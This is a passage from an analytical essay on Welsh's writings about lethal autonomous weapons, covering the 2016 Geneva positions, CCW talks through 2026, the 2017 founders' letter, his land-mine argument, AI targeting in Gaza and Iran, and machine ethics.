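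The officers chose the word "tank" in the rule, and the engineers chose the pictures, the labels and how confident the network must be before the drone attacks. The training process determined which objects the word actually covers. If Welsh's ban applies only to the written rule, it permits this drone and does not cover the part most likely to kill the wrong person. A ban on everything that determines the target would cover nearly every weapon that recognises targets with modern AI, including those that Welsh wanted researchers to improve.

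Welsh contrasted rules that humans had "defined or approved" with rules "not subject to human review", and gave the example of a computer model that recommends climate policy, which people can accept or reject. His wording suggests that a learned recogniser is acceptable if people test it thoroughly, freeze the tested version and submit it for approval again whenever they retrain it. A drone that kept changing how it identified tanks during the war would break the rule. This seems the most sensible version of the proposal, but it depends almost entirely on the quality of the testing.

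Welsh based this on the legal reviews under Article 36, and wrote that autonomous weapons in service were already subject to them. This gives the reviews too much credit. The duty binds only parties to the 1977 protocol, which the United States is not, although it does review its weapons. Each state also reviews its own weapons. When delegates discussed the subject in Geneva that April, according to Wareham, China called the reviews "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". India noted that not all states carry them out, and asked those that do how often they had rejected a weapon. Brazil doubted that a protocol written with human actions in mind applied well to machines.

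### Four positions in Geneva

The discussion took place at the third informal CCW meeting, which 94 states attended from 11 to 15 April 2016. Welsh reported on it the following week, again in The Conversation. He found that states generally agreed that humanitarian law applies to LAWS, that commanders are responsible for their robots as they are for their soldiers, and that nobody may use robots to commit massacres. Beyond that, he saw four positions.

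The first was to rely on existing law, as Britain wanted. The argument was that existing law had worked for aeroplanes and submarines when they were new, and would work for robots. Wareham records that Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey also considered it sufficient. Britain told the meeting that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define", but then defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that would understand what a commander intends and why, a definition no weapon could meet. India complained that such definitions were "self-serving", because states drew them up to prohibit weapons or to whitewash them.

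Welsh headed the second position "Ban machine learning" and assigned it to France. The heading overstates the French position, because he reported that France considered a ban "premature" but was open to regulating weapons that learn, and "might" support a ban on them in future. The concern was unpredictability. This fits Wareham's record of the meeting, in which the French said that a lethal autonomous weapon would adapt to its surroundings and would not be "entirely predictable".

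The third heading, "Ban 'off the loop' with a 'human in the wider loop'", is confusing because the first states Welsh named under it, the Netherlands and Switzerland, opposed such a ban. "Human in the wider loop" means that people set the rules of engagement and decide to use the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets by itself. Welsh wrote that the Dutch and Swiss thought such weapons could be lawful and under meaningful human control. He added that Britain, France and Canada spoke against banning them, before naming the states that wanted the ban, "the Holy See and 13 other nations".

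The meeting's records confirm the states' positions. Wareham lists the 14 as Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. Switzerland called a ban "premature", and the Netherlands said it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control but could not support a moratorium either. Welsh wrote that the 14 wanted a human to intervene in every decision to kill. Some may have wanted slightly less, since Cuba asked for "oversight by a human controller", which could describe a human on the loop.

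The Dutch government had taken the idea of the wider loop from the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report its ministers had commissioned. In its replies to the lower house of parliament, it explained the idea through NATO's six-phase procedure for choosing and attacking targets. Humans decide the mandate, the rules of engagement, the type of target, the choice of weapon and the acceptable harm to civilians. The machine acts at the end of the fifth phase, and humans assess the results in the sixth. The government said that the selection and attack can in principle be autonomous if humans have enough control before and after.

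Dutch opposition parties were unconvinced. The Greens wanted at least a human on the loop, and other members cited the peace organisation PAX, which had warned that criteria programmed in advance go out of date quickly in a changing battle. The government replied that a commander who expects such changes should not use the weapon, and that with current technology it could be used lawfully in very few situations. This answer makes the government's position more cautious than it first sounds, but it depends on a commander knowing beforehand how a battle will change. It also depends on people having programmed the features of the targets, which nobody does when the weapon uses a learned recogniser.

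The last position Welsh described was to ban even drones with human pilots, and he again attributed it to Pakistan and Palestine. Pakistan's own statement that week does not fit this well, because it defined autonomy as the "ability to select targets", and in a piloted drone the human selects the targets.

The table shows what each position would mean for four weapons. One of them, Sea Hunter, was an experimental crewless American ship that could follow submarines. It was unarmed in 2016, so the table covers a hypothetical version that the navy has armed and allowed to attack by itself.

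| Position | Armed Sea Hunter | Phalanx | Naval mines | Piloted drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | Legal if it can comply | Legal | Legal within existing limits | Legal |
| Ban machine learning | Legal unless it rewrites its own rules | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Require a human in each attack | Banned | Needs an exemption | Need an exemption | Legal |
| Ban piloted drones too | Banned | Needs an exemption | Need an exemption | Banned |

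The four positions in Welsh's article cover what the Holy See wanted but leave out the states that mattered most, those best placed to build the weapons. The United States told the meeting that autonomy could make weapons more precise, and Israel saw possible military and humanitarian benefits. Wareham writes that China and Russia spent much of the week reacting to others without revealing their own views.

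### The machine's rule book

Welsh tried to make the differences precise by using Alan Turing's idea of a machine that mechanically applies rules to symbols. Formally, he wrote, an AI is such a Turing machine. A ban on machine learning therefore prohibits AIs that update their own rule book for lethal decisions, while a ban on "wider loop" weapons prohibits AIs from making lethal decisions even with a rule book that humans wrote.

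This account uses "rule" in two senses. The rules that a neural network applies mechanically are instructions to multiply and add numbers, and humans wrote those. The rule a lawyer cares about, that tanks are targets and tractors are not, is spread across numbers that nobody chose individually. The account also fails to distinguish learning before use from learning during use. Welsh's example of a self-learning AI was AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had learned by playing many games against itself, but its makers stopped its learning before the match. If an AlphaGo in charge of missiles were treated the same way, no human would have written its rule book, but it would not be updating that rule book when it fired.

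The ban on machine learning comes closest to Welsh's January proposal, since a machine that rewrites its lethal rules has taken humans out of the policy loop. Like the 14 states, he wanted humans in the firing loop, but only where the pace of battle allowed, while they wanted it made law. In April he did not mention his proposal or say which position he preferred. He concluded that an AlphaGo that obeyed the principles of distinction and proportionality "would not be clearly illegal, just arguably so".

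ScienceAlert republished Welsh's April report under a headline saying that nobody knew how best to regulate killer robots. Neither 2016 article seems to have drawn a published reply. The Conversation's *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* (2016) argued that Australia should take the lead on a ban, but it appeared on 14 April, before Welsh's report.

### The talks from 2016 to 2026

Welsh predicted that states would set up a panel of government experts and that existing law would apply in the meantime. His prediction about the panel was safe, because the April meeting had already recommended that states consider one. The CCW's review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts that December, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) lists this as the conference's first decision. The group first met in November 2017 and again in April 2018, when Wareham counted 84 participating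 countries.

It produced little that is binding. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the next review conference, in December 2021, ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules. From 2022 France, Germany and several other European states argued for a compromise that would ban autonomous weapons operating entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. Welsh had suggested something similar in January 2016, though there is no sign that they took the idea from him.

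In 2023 the parties told the group to draw up elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", so that it could work on the contents without first deciding whether they would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners.

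Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed resolutions that urged progress in the CCW but could not bind it. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported the 2024 resolution. The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In October 2026 the number of supporting states rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

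The expert group met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. Some delegations still shared the French worry about unpredictable machines. Reaching Critical Will noted that, in discussions before the March session, one delegation wanted unpredictable systems prohibited and others complained that earlier wording on predictability had disappeared from the draft. On the last day of the second session, the group adopted its report by consensus, with a set of elements, as its chair later told the United Nations committee preparing the review conference. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

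Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, compared with the 14 that wanted a ban in 2016. Many of the newcomers, however, want regulation rather than a complete ban.

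Decisions required consensus, and there was none on binding rules. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. After four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years developing new rules, but left open whether these would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

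Existing law therefore still governs these weapons, as Welsh said it would, and probably will until at least 2028. Each year of talks without agreement suits the states that wanted no new treaty. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that governments should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW.

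## The 2017 founders' letter and the claim that robots can save lives in war

The new Group of Governmental Experts was due to first meet on 21 August 2017, but the session was cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. At the same time, Toby Walsh released a second open letter at the opening of an AI conference in Melbourne. This time the signatories were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, including Musk, Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

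In the Future of Life Institute's three-paragraph *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders welcomed the expert group and offered it technical advice. They warned that LAWS "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare". The 2015 letter had named gunpowder and nuclear arms as the first two. The founders also warned that despots and terrorists could turn LAWS on innocent people, and that hackers could make the weapons misbehave. They asked the parties to the CCW to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but did not ask for a ban.

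Walsh's university told journalists in a press release, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), that the letter urged the UN to ban the use of these weapons internationally. The letter itself did not use the word "ban", and Morris (2017) noticed that it was "more circumspect", although his own article was headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. A government could meet the letter's request with export controls, or with a rule that a human must supervise each weapon. Some founders certainly wanted more. Russell, who signed as the founder of a small company, called for a treaty to prevent "vast swarms of lethal microdrones", and Bengio compared the weapons to biological and chemical ones. But it is unclear how many of the others would have signed a letter that used the word "ban".

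Scimex's *Killer robots* collects comments by four Australian academics. Anthony Finn, who directed a defence research institute, thought autonomous weapons might well reduce harm to civilians, and noted that the law requires them to be reasonable, not perfect. Mary-Anne Williams had signed the 2015 letter but now doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. Welsh was not among the four, and he does not seem to have published a reply to the 2017 letter.

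### Three uses for military robots

Welsh's next article in The Conversation, *Three ways robots can save lives in war*, appeared on 13 November 2017, the day the postponed expert meeting opened in Geneva. It mentions neither the meeting nor the letter. It links to his book, *Ethics and Security Automata*, which Routledge had published four days earlier with a 2018 date. Welsh wrote that AI weapons "are not being developed as weapons of mass destruction" but as weapons of "precise destruction", which could be read as an answer to Russell. That may be true of the developers' intentions, but Russell feared what a buyer could do with a million such weapons.

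The first use was bomb disposal. Robots already investigate and defuse improvised bombs, mostly under remote control, and Welsh expected later models to do everything the human team does in the film *The Hurt Locker*. "No one objects to robot bomb disposal," he wrote. That is correct, but these robots don't kill anyone and a person usually steers them, so public acceptance of them doesn't justify robots that shoot.

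The second was clearing buildings room by room. In the Second World War, soldiers died picking up whisky bottles and cigarette packets with pressure switches underneath, and Welsh noted that ISIS disguised its traps as bricks and stones. He thought robots could find such traps with smaller versions of airport luggage sensors. He wrote that the Pointman Tactical Robot and the iRobot Negotiator could already climb stairs and search buildings, and he expected their successors to carry weapons and act more independently.

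Searching for traps requires no lethal autonomy either. Fighting inside the building might, because concrete blocks radio signals and the operator could lose contact just as the robot meets someone. The robot would then have to tell a gunman from a family hiding in the bathroom, or from a gunman who has dropped his rifle. Welsh could have used the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's long-standing argument here that a robot can wait until someone shoots at it, whereas a soldier who opens a door has a fraction of a second to decide and may die if he hesitates. Waiting only helps if the army is prepared to lose expensive robots to spare people it cannot identify.

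His third use was guarding safe havens for refugees, to prevent massacres like those in Rwanda and at Srebrenica. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the UN force to a few hundred while the genocide went on. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces held Dutch peacekeepers hostage and threatened to kill them if NATO's air strikes continued. These are good examples for his argument, because threats of this kind would not work against robots. However, the governments behind both missions were also unwilling to fight, and somebody would still have had to order the robots to shoot.

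Welsh named the air defences Patriot and Phalanx for this task, along with two South Korean sentry guns that can shoot at people, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II. He called the sentries "widely fielded", which overstated their use. The maker of the Super aEgis II told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards, so a human operator now had to enter a password before the gun would fire.

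The customers had good reason to think a human would have time to decide. An incoming missile may leave only seconds, but a man takes about six minutes to walk across 500 metres of open ground. In that time a human can look at him through the camera, call out a warning and decide whether to shoot. Leaving the decision to the gun would also be dangerous in the places Welsh had in mind. Many of the killers in Rwanda carried machetes, which are farm tools, and looked like their victims. A gun that fired at anyone who crossed the perimeter would kill refugees who arrived at night. Of Welsh's three uses, only fighting inside a building gives much reason to let a machine decide by itself to kill a person.

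### The land-mine argument

After the three uses, Welsh turned to the general question of whether machines should make lethal decisions at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Armies have let devices choose whom to kill since at least the American Civil War, when Confederate troops laid "torpedoes", as people then called land mines.
2. A computer takes account of more variables than a pressure fuse, but handing the targeting decision to it is morally the same choice.
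3. If a machine can perform a lawful military task more precisely than humans, and with less risk of error, it is "arguably right" to let it.
4. So armies may delegate decisions to kill to machines that meet this standard.

The first premise is true, but people may have been wrong to cross a moral line long ago. Welsh tried to show that people at the time did not think it was wrong. Mines killed several of General Sherman's men when they stormed Fort McAllister in Georgia in December 1864, yet Sherman did not treat the Confederate commander, Major Anderson, as a war criminal and had him to dinner.

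Sherman's *Memoirs* (1875) make this a poor example. Five days before the assault, he came upon a young officer whose leg had been shattered by a mine on the road to Savannah. He wrote that this was "not war, but murder", and forced Confederate prisoners to walk ahead with picks and spades to dig up the other mines or set them off. He objected that the Confederates had offered no resistance there and had given no warning. At the fort, the mines protected a garrison that fought, which may be why he could dine with its commander. Nothing in the episode suggests that he cared whether a man or a device had picked the victim, so it doesn't help Welsh's opponents much either.

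The 1997 treaty is a bigger problem for the argument. Welsh mentioned in passing that it had banned anti-personnel mines, but he did not give its definition of such a mine, which is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty allows the same charge if a soldier watching the path sets it off. States that joined the treaty therefore prohibited the version of Welsh's precedent in which no human makes the final decision.

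They did so because of what the mines did to civilians, though, not because they thought a device should never kill. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and it may lie in the ground for decades. In the Scimex comments, the computer scientist James Harland recalled that old mines still kill or maim hundreds of people a year in countries such as Vietnam. A robot might be able to tell soldiers from children, and its owner could switch it off when the war ended. The treaty also doesn't ban anti-tank mines, although they kill tank crews without a human deciding to. They would have been a better precedent for Welsh, because anyone who thinks that only a human may ever decide to kill has to explain why armies may use them.

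The second premise makes the third harder to defend. Welsh needs the extra variables to make no moral difference when he compares a robot with a mine, but they are also the only reason to expect the robot to kill fewer civilians. He could reply that the variables change the results of delegation without changing its nature. That reply is consistent, but an opponent who objects to the nature of delegation will object to mines too. Welsh's *Army of None* (2018), a review of Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, mentions Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against mines and then co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

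Two years later, in *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, Welsh (2019) used the comparison in proposing wording for two possible protocols to the CCW. He divided targeting into three functions: defining which kinds of object to attack, selecting an object that fits, and engaging it. Under his definitions, a land mine is an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets by itself, while humans define what those targets are.

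His Draft A, an interpretation of what the campaigners wanted, requires a human to approve each attack but exempts anti-tank and naval mines, some torpedoes and missiles, and guns like Phalanx. His Draft B requires only the Dutch "human in the wider loop", who defines the targets. It would permit a Taranis drone that attacked by itself, which Draft A would ban. Welsh thought Draft B had a better chance of consensus because it banned no existing weapon. Both drafts require a named officer to take responsibility before anyone switches the weapon on, and both require the weapon to keep auditable records.

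The exemptions in Welsh's Draft A don't cover anti-personnel mines, so the draft would outlaw the weapon he cited in 2017 to show that delegation was nothing new.

Quillette's August 2018 essay *In Defence of Combat Robots* makes a related argument. Its style and concerns resemble Welsh's, and he has written about twenty pieces for the magazine, but his authorship is unconfirmed. The essayist argues that machines don't really decide anything. If a programmer writes a rule to shoot any human who wears an enemy uniform and carries a weapon, the programmer has made the decision and the machine executes it. The essayist holds that engineers who train a neural network also make its decisions, and calls those who can't explain what their network does "reckless and negligent".

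This gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but the programmer decides months before the battle that the robot should kill anyone who fits a description, and never sees the person who does. Under the rule in the example, the robot would kill a soldier walking towards it to surrender with his rifle held over his head.

### How precise is AI targeting?

Welsh admitted that his third premise contained "a big technical 'if'". By 2026 there was more evidence about that "if", and it was mixed. The Ukrainian tests showed that AI guidance can steer a drone to a moving target that an operator has chosen. When the alternative is firing unguided artillery at a village, this can save civilian lives and use fewer shells. But accurate guidance does little to protect civilians if the wrong people are on the target list.

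Armies now use AI to draw up these lists too. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used a program called Lavender to mark men in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said the officers knew about one name in ten was wrong, and often spent only around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists.

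The worst known case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven software, which uses AI to help staff find and choose targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) relays press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

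Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It also reported that he said a human makes the final decision.

The Minab strike makes Welsh's standard look incomplete, though it does not refute him, because Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon and the cause of the strike is still disputed. If outdated intelligence was to blame, a perfectly accurate missile would still have hit the school. Speed also matters, because of Russell's point about more frequent use. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks and hits the wrong target in 4 percent of them. If AI cuts the error rate to 1 percent but lets the army make 1,000 attacks, the number of wrong targets rises from four to ten. The AI would meet Welsh's condition of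 less risk of error than humans, even though more innocent people would die.

Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations then at the University of Kent, had anticipated part of this in an article for The Conversation, which The Next Web republished as *AI has already been weaponized* (2018). The article followed a UN meeting at which the United States argued, as Welsh had, that autonomous weapons could make attacks more precise and the law easier to follow. Bode called it "highly speculative" that such weapons would ever be able to follow humanitarian law. Bode argued that the legal definition of a civilian is not written in a way that anyone could program, and that camera images had often not been enough for drone crews in Afghanistan to tell civilians from fighters.

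Bode also thought the debate focused too much on the future. States kept their existing air defences out of the discussion by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems". Yet everyday use of these systems was already setting the standard for how much a human had to do. Drone operators already relied on algorithms to propose targets, and they found the proposals harder to question because they could not see how the algorithms had arrived at them.

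The last point has held up best. In both Gaza and Iran, the argument has been about humans who approved what a computer presented to them. Bode's claim that machines cannot make the necessary judgements is less secure. The Afghanistan example shows that people looking at the same pictures also fail, and a machine would only have to fail less often to be an improvement.

The Quillette essayist makes this comparison with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile crew shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The essayist argues that a modern autonomous system could have identified the airliner in 50 milliseconds by sending a radio query to its transponder. That may be right, and a missile battery that did not fire at anything with a civilian transponder would be a real improvement. But the check works only if the aircraft's equipment is working. On the RAF Tornado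 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, the device that should have answered the query had probably failed.

### Writing the rules down

Welsh wrote that his "if" also required robots with some representation of what is legal and moral. This is the subject of machine ethics, the field to which his book *Ethics and Security Automata* contributes. Its chapters follow the order of a software project, from requirements and design to testing and production. In his thesis, Welsh describes the method as starting with test cases and then developing code that gives the right answer to each. The programmer draws a graph showing what kinds of people and things are in the situation, what each action would cause, and which results are good or bad. A computer can turn the graph into statements in logic, which trigger duties such as rescuing someone in danger. If two duties clash, the program ranks what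 is at stake in six tiers, from fairness and autonomy through basic needs to wants.

Welsh explained how the code grows to handle new cases on *The Good Robot*, a podcast by a roboticist at his university (Bartneck, 2020). In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Given a value for a life and a value for throwing the switch, the program diverts the trolley to save the five. But the same program would let a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Welsh therefore adds a true-or-false variable for whether the person who would die had accepted the risk. This variable could also help separate soldiers from civilians, though conscripts have accepted little of the risk they face.

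Welsh acknowledged to Bartneck that his code worked on about 70 test cases, in a closed world where somebody had already given the program a description of everything relevant. Much of the law depends on what a reasonable person would do, and he thought reproducing that in a machine would be "extraordinarily difficult". He compared the task to the search for a way to measure longitude at sea, which took centuries, and guessed that it would take another 40 or 50 years, until about the 2060s. His 2017 article about saving lives in war said that "superhuman performance in ethics may become possible" but didn't give a timescale that would have helped readers judge the claim.

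That forecast now looks too slow for the reasoning. Language models can discuss a described case, including what a reasonable person would do, without a programmer writing any duties in logic. But their reasoning is harder to inspect than Welsh's graphs, and his draft protocols would require a weapon's reasoning to be open to inspection. Welsh had also pointed out to Bartneck that moral rules are often the easy part. He discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Everyone agrees that a car should brake for a pedestrian, but this one failed because it did not recognise her as one.

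Welsh's views have changed little. He did not discuss weapons in his 2025 interview with Quillette, but when asked which human values AI should follow, he said it should forget abstract values and comply with the law of the country it is in. He had similarly told Bartneck that a robot in New Zealand should start with New Zealand law. He said AI could understand the law, since GPT-3.5 had passed the bar exam. Its successor, GPT-4, was the model that passed, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He added that common sense was much harder for machines, and that an expensive robot had needed 45 minutes to fold a basket of laundry.

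Complying with the law in war requires the ability to establish the facts as well as the ability to apply the law to them. A bar exam gives the candidate the facts, but a sentry robot has to detect whether the man at the fence is holding a rifle or a spade.
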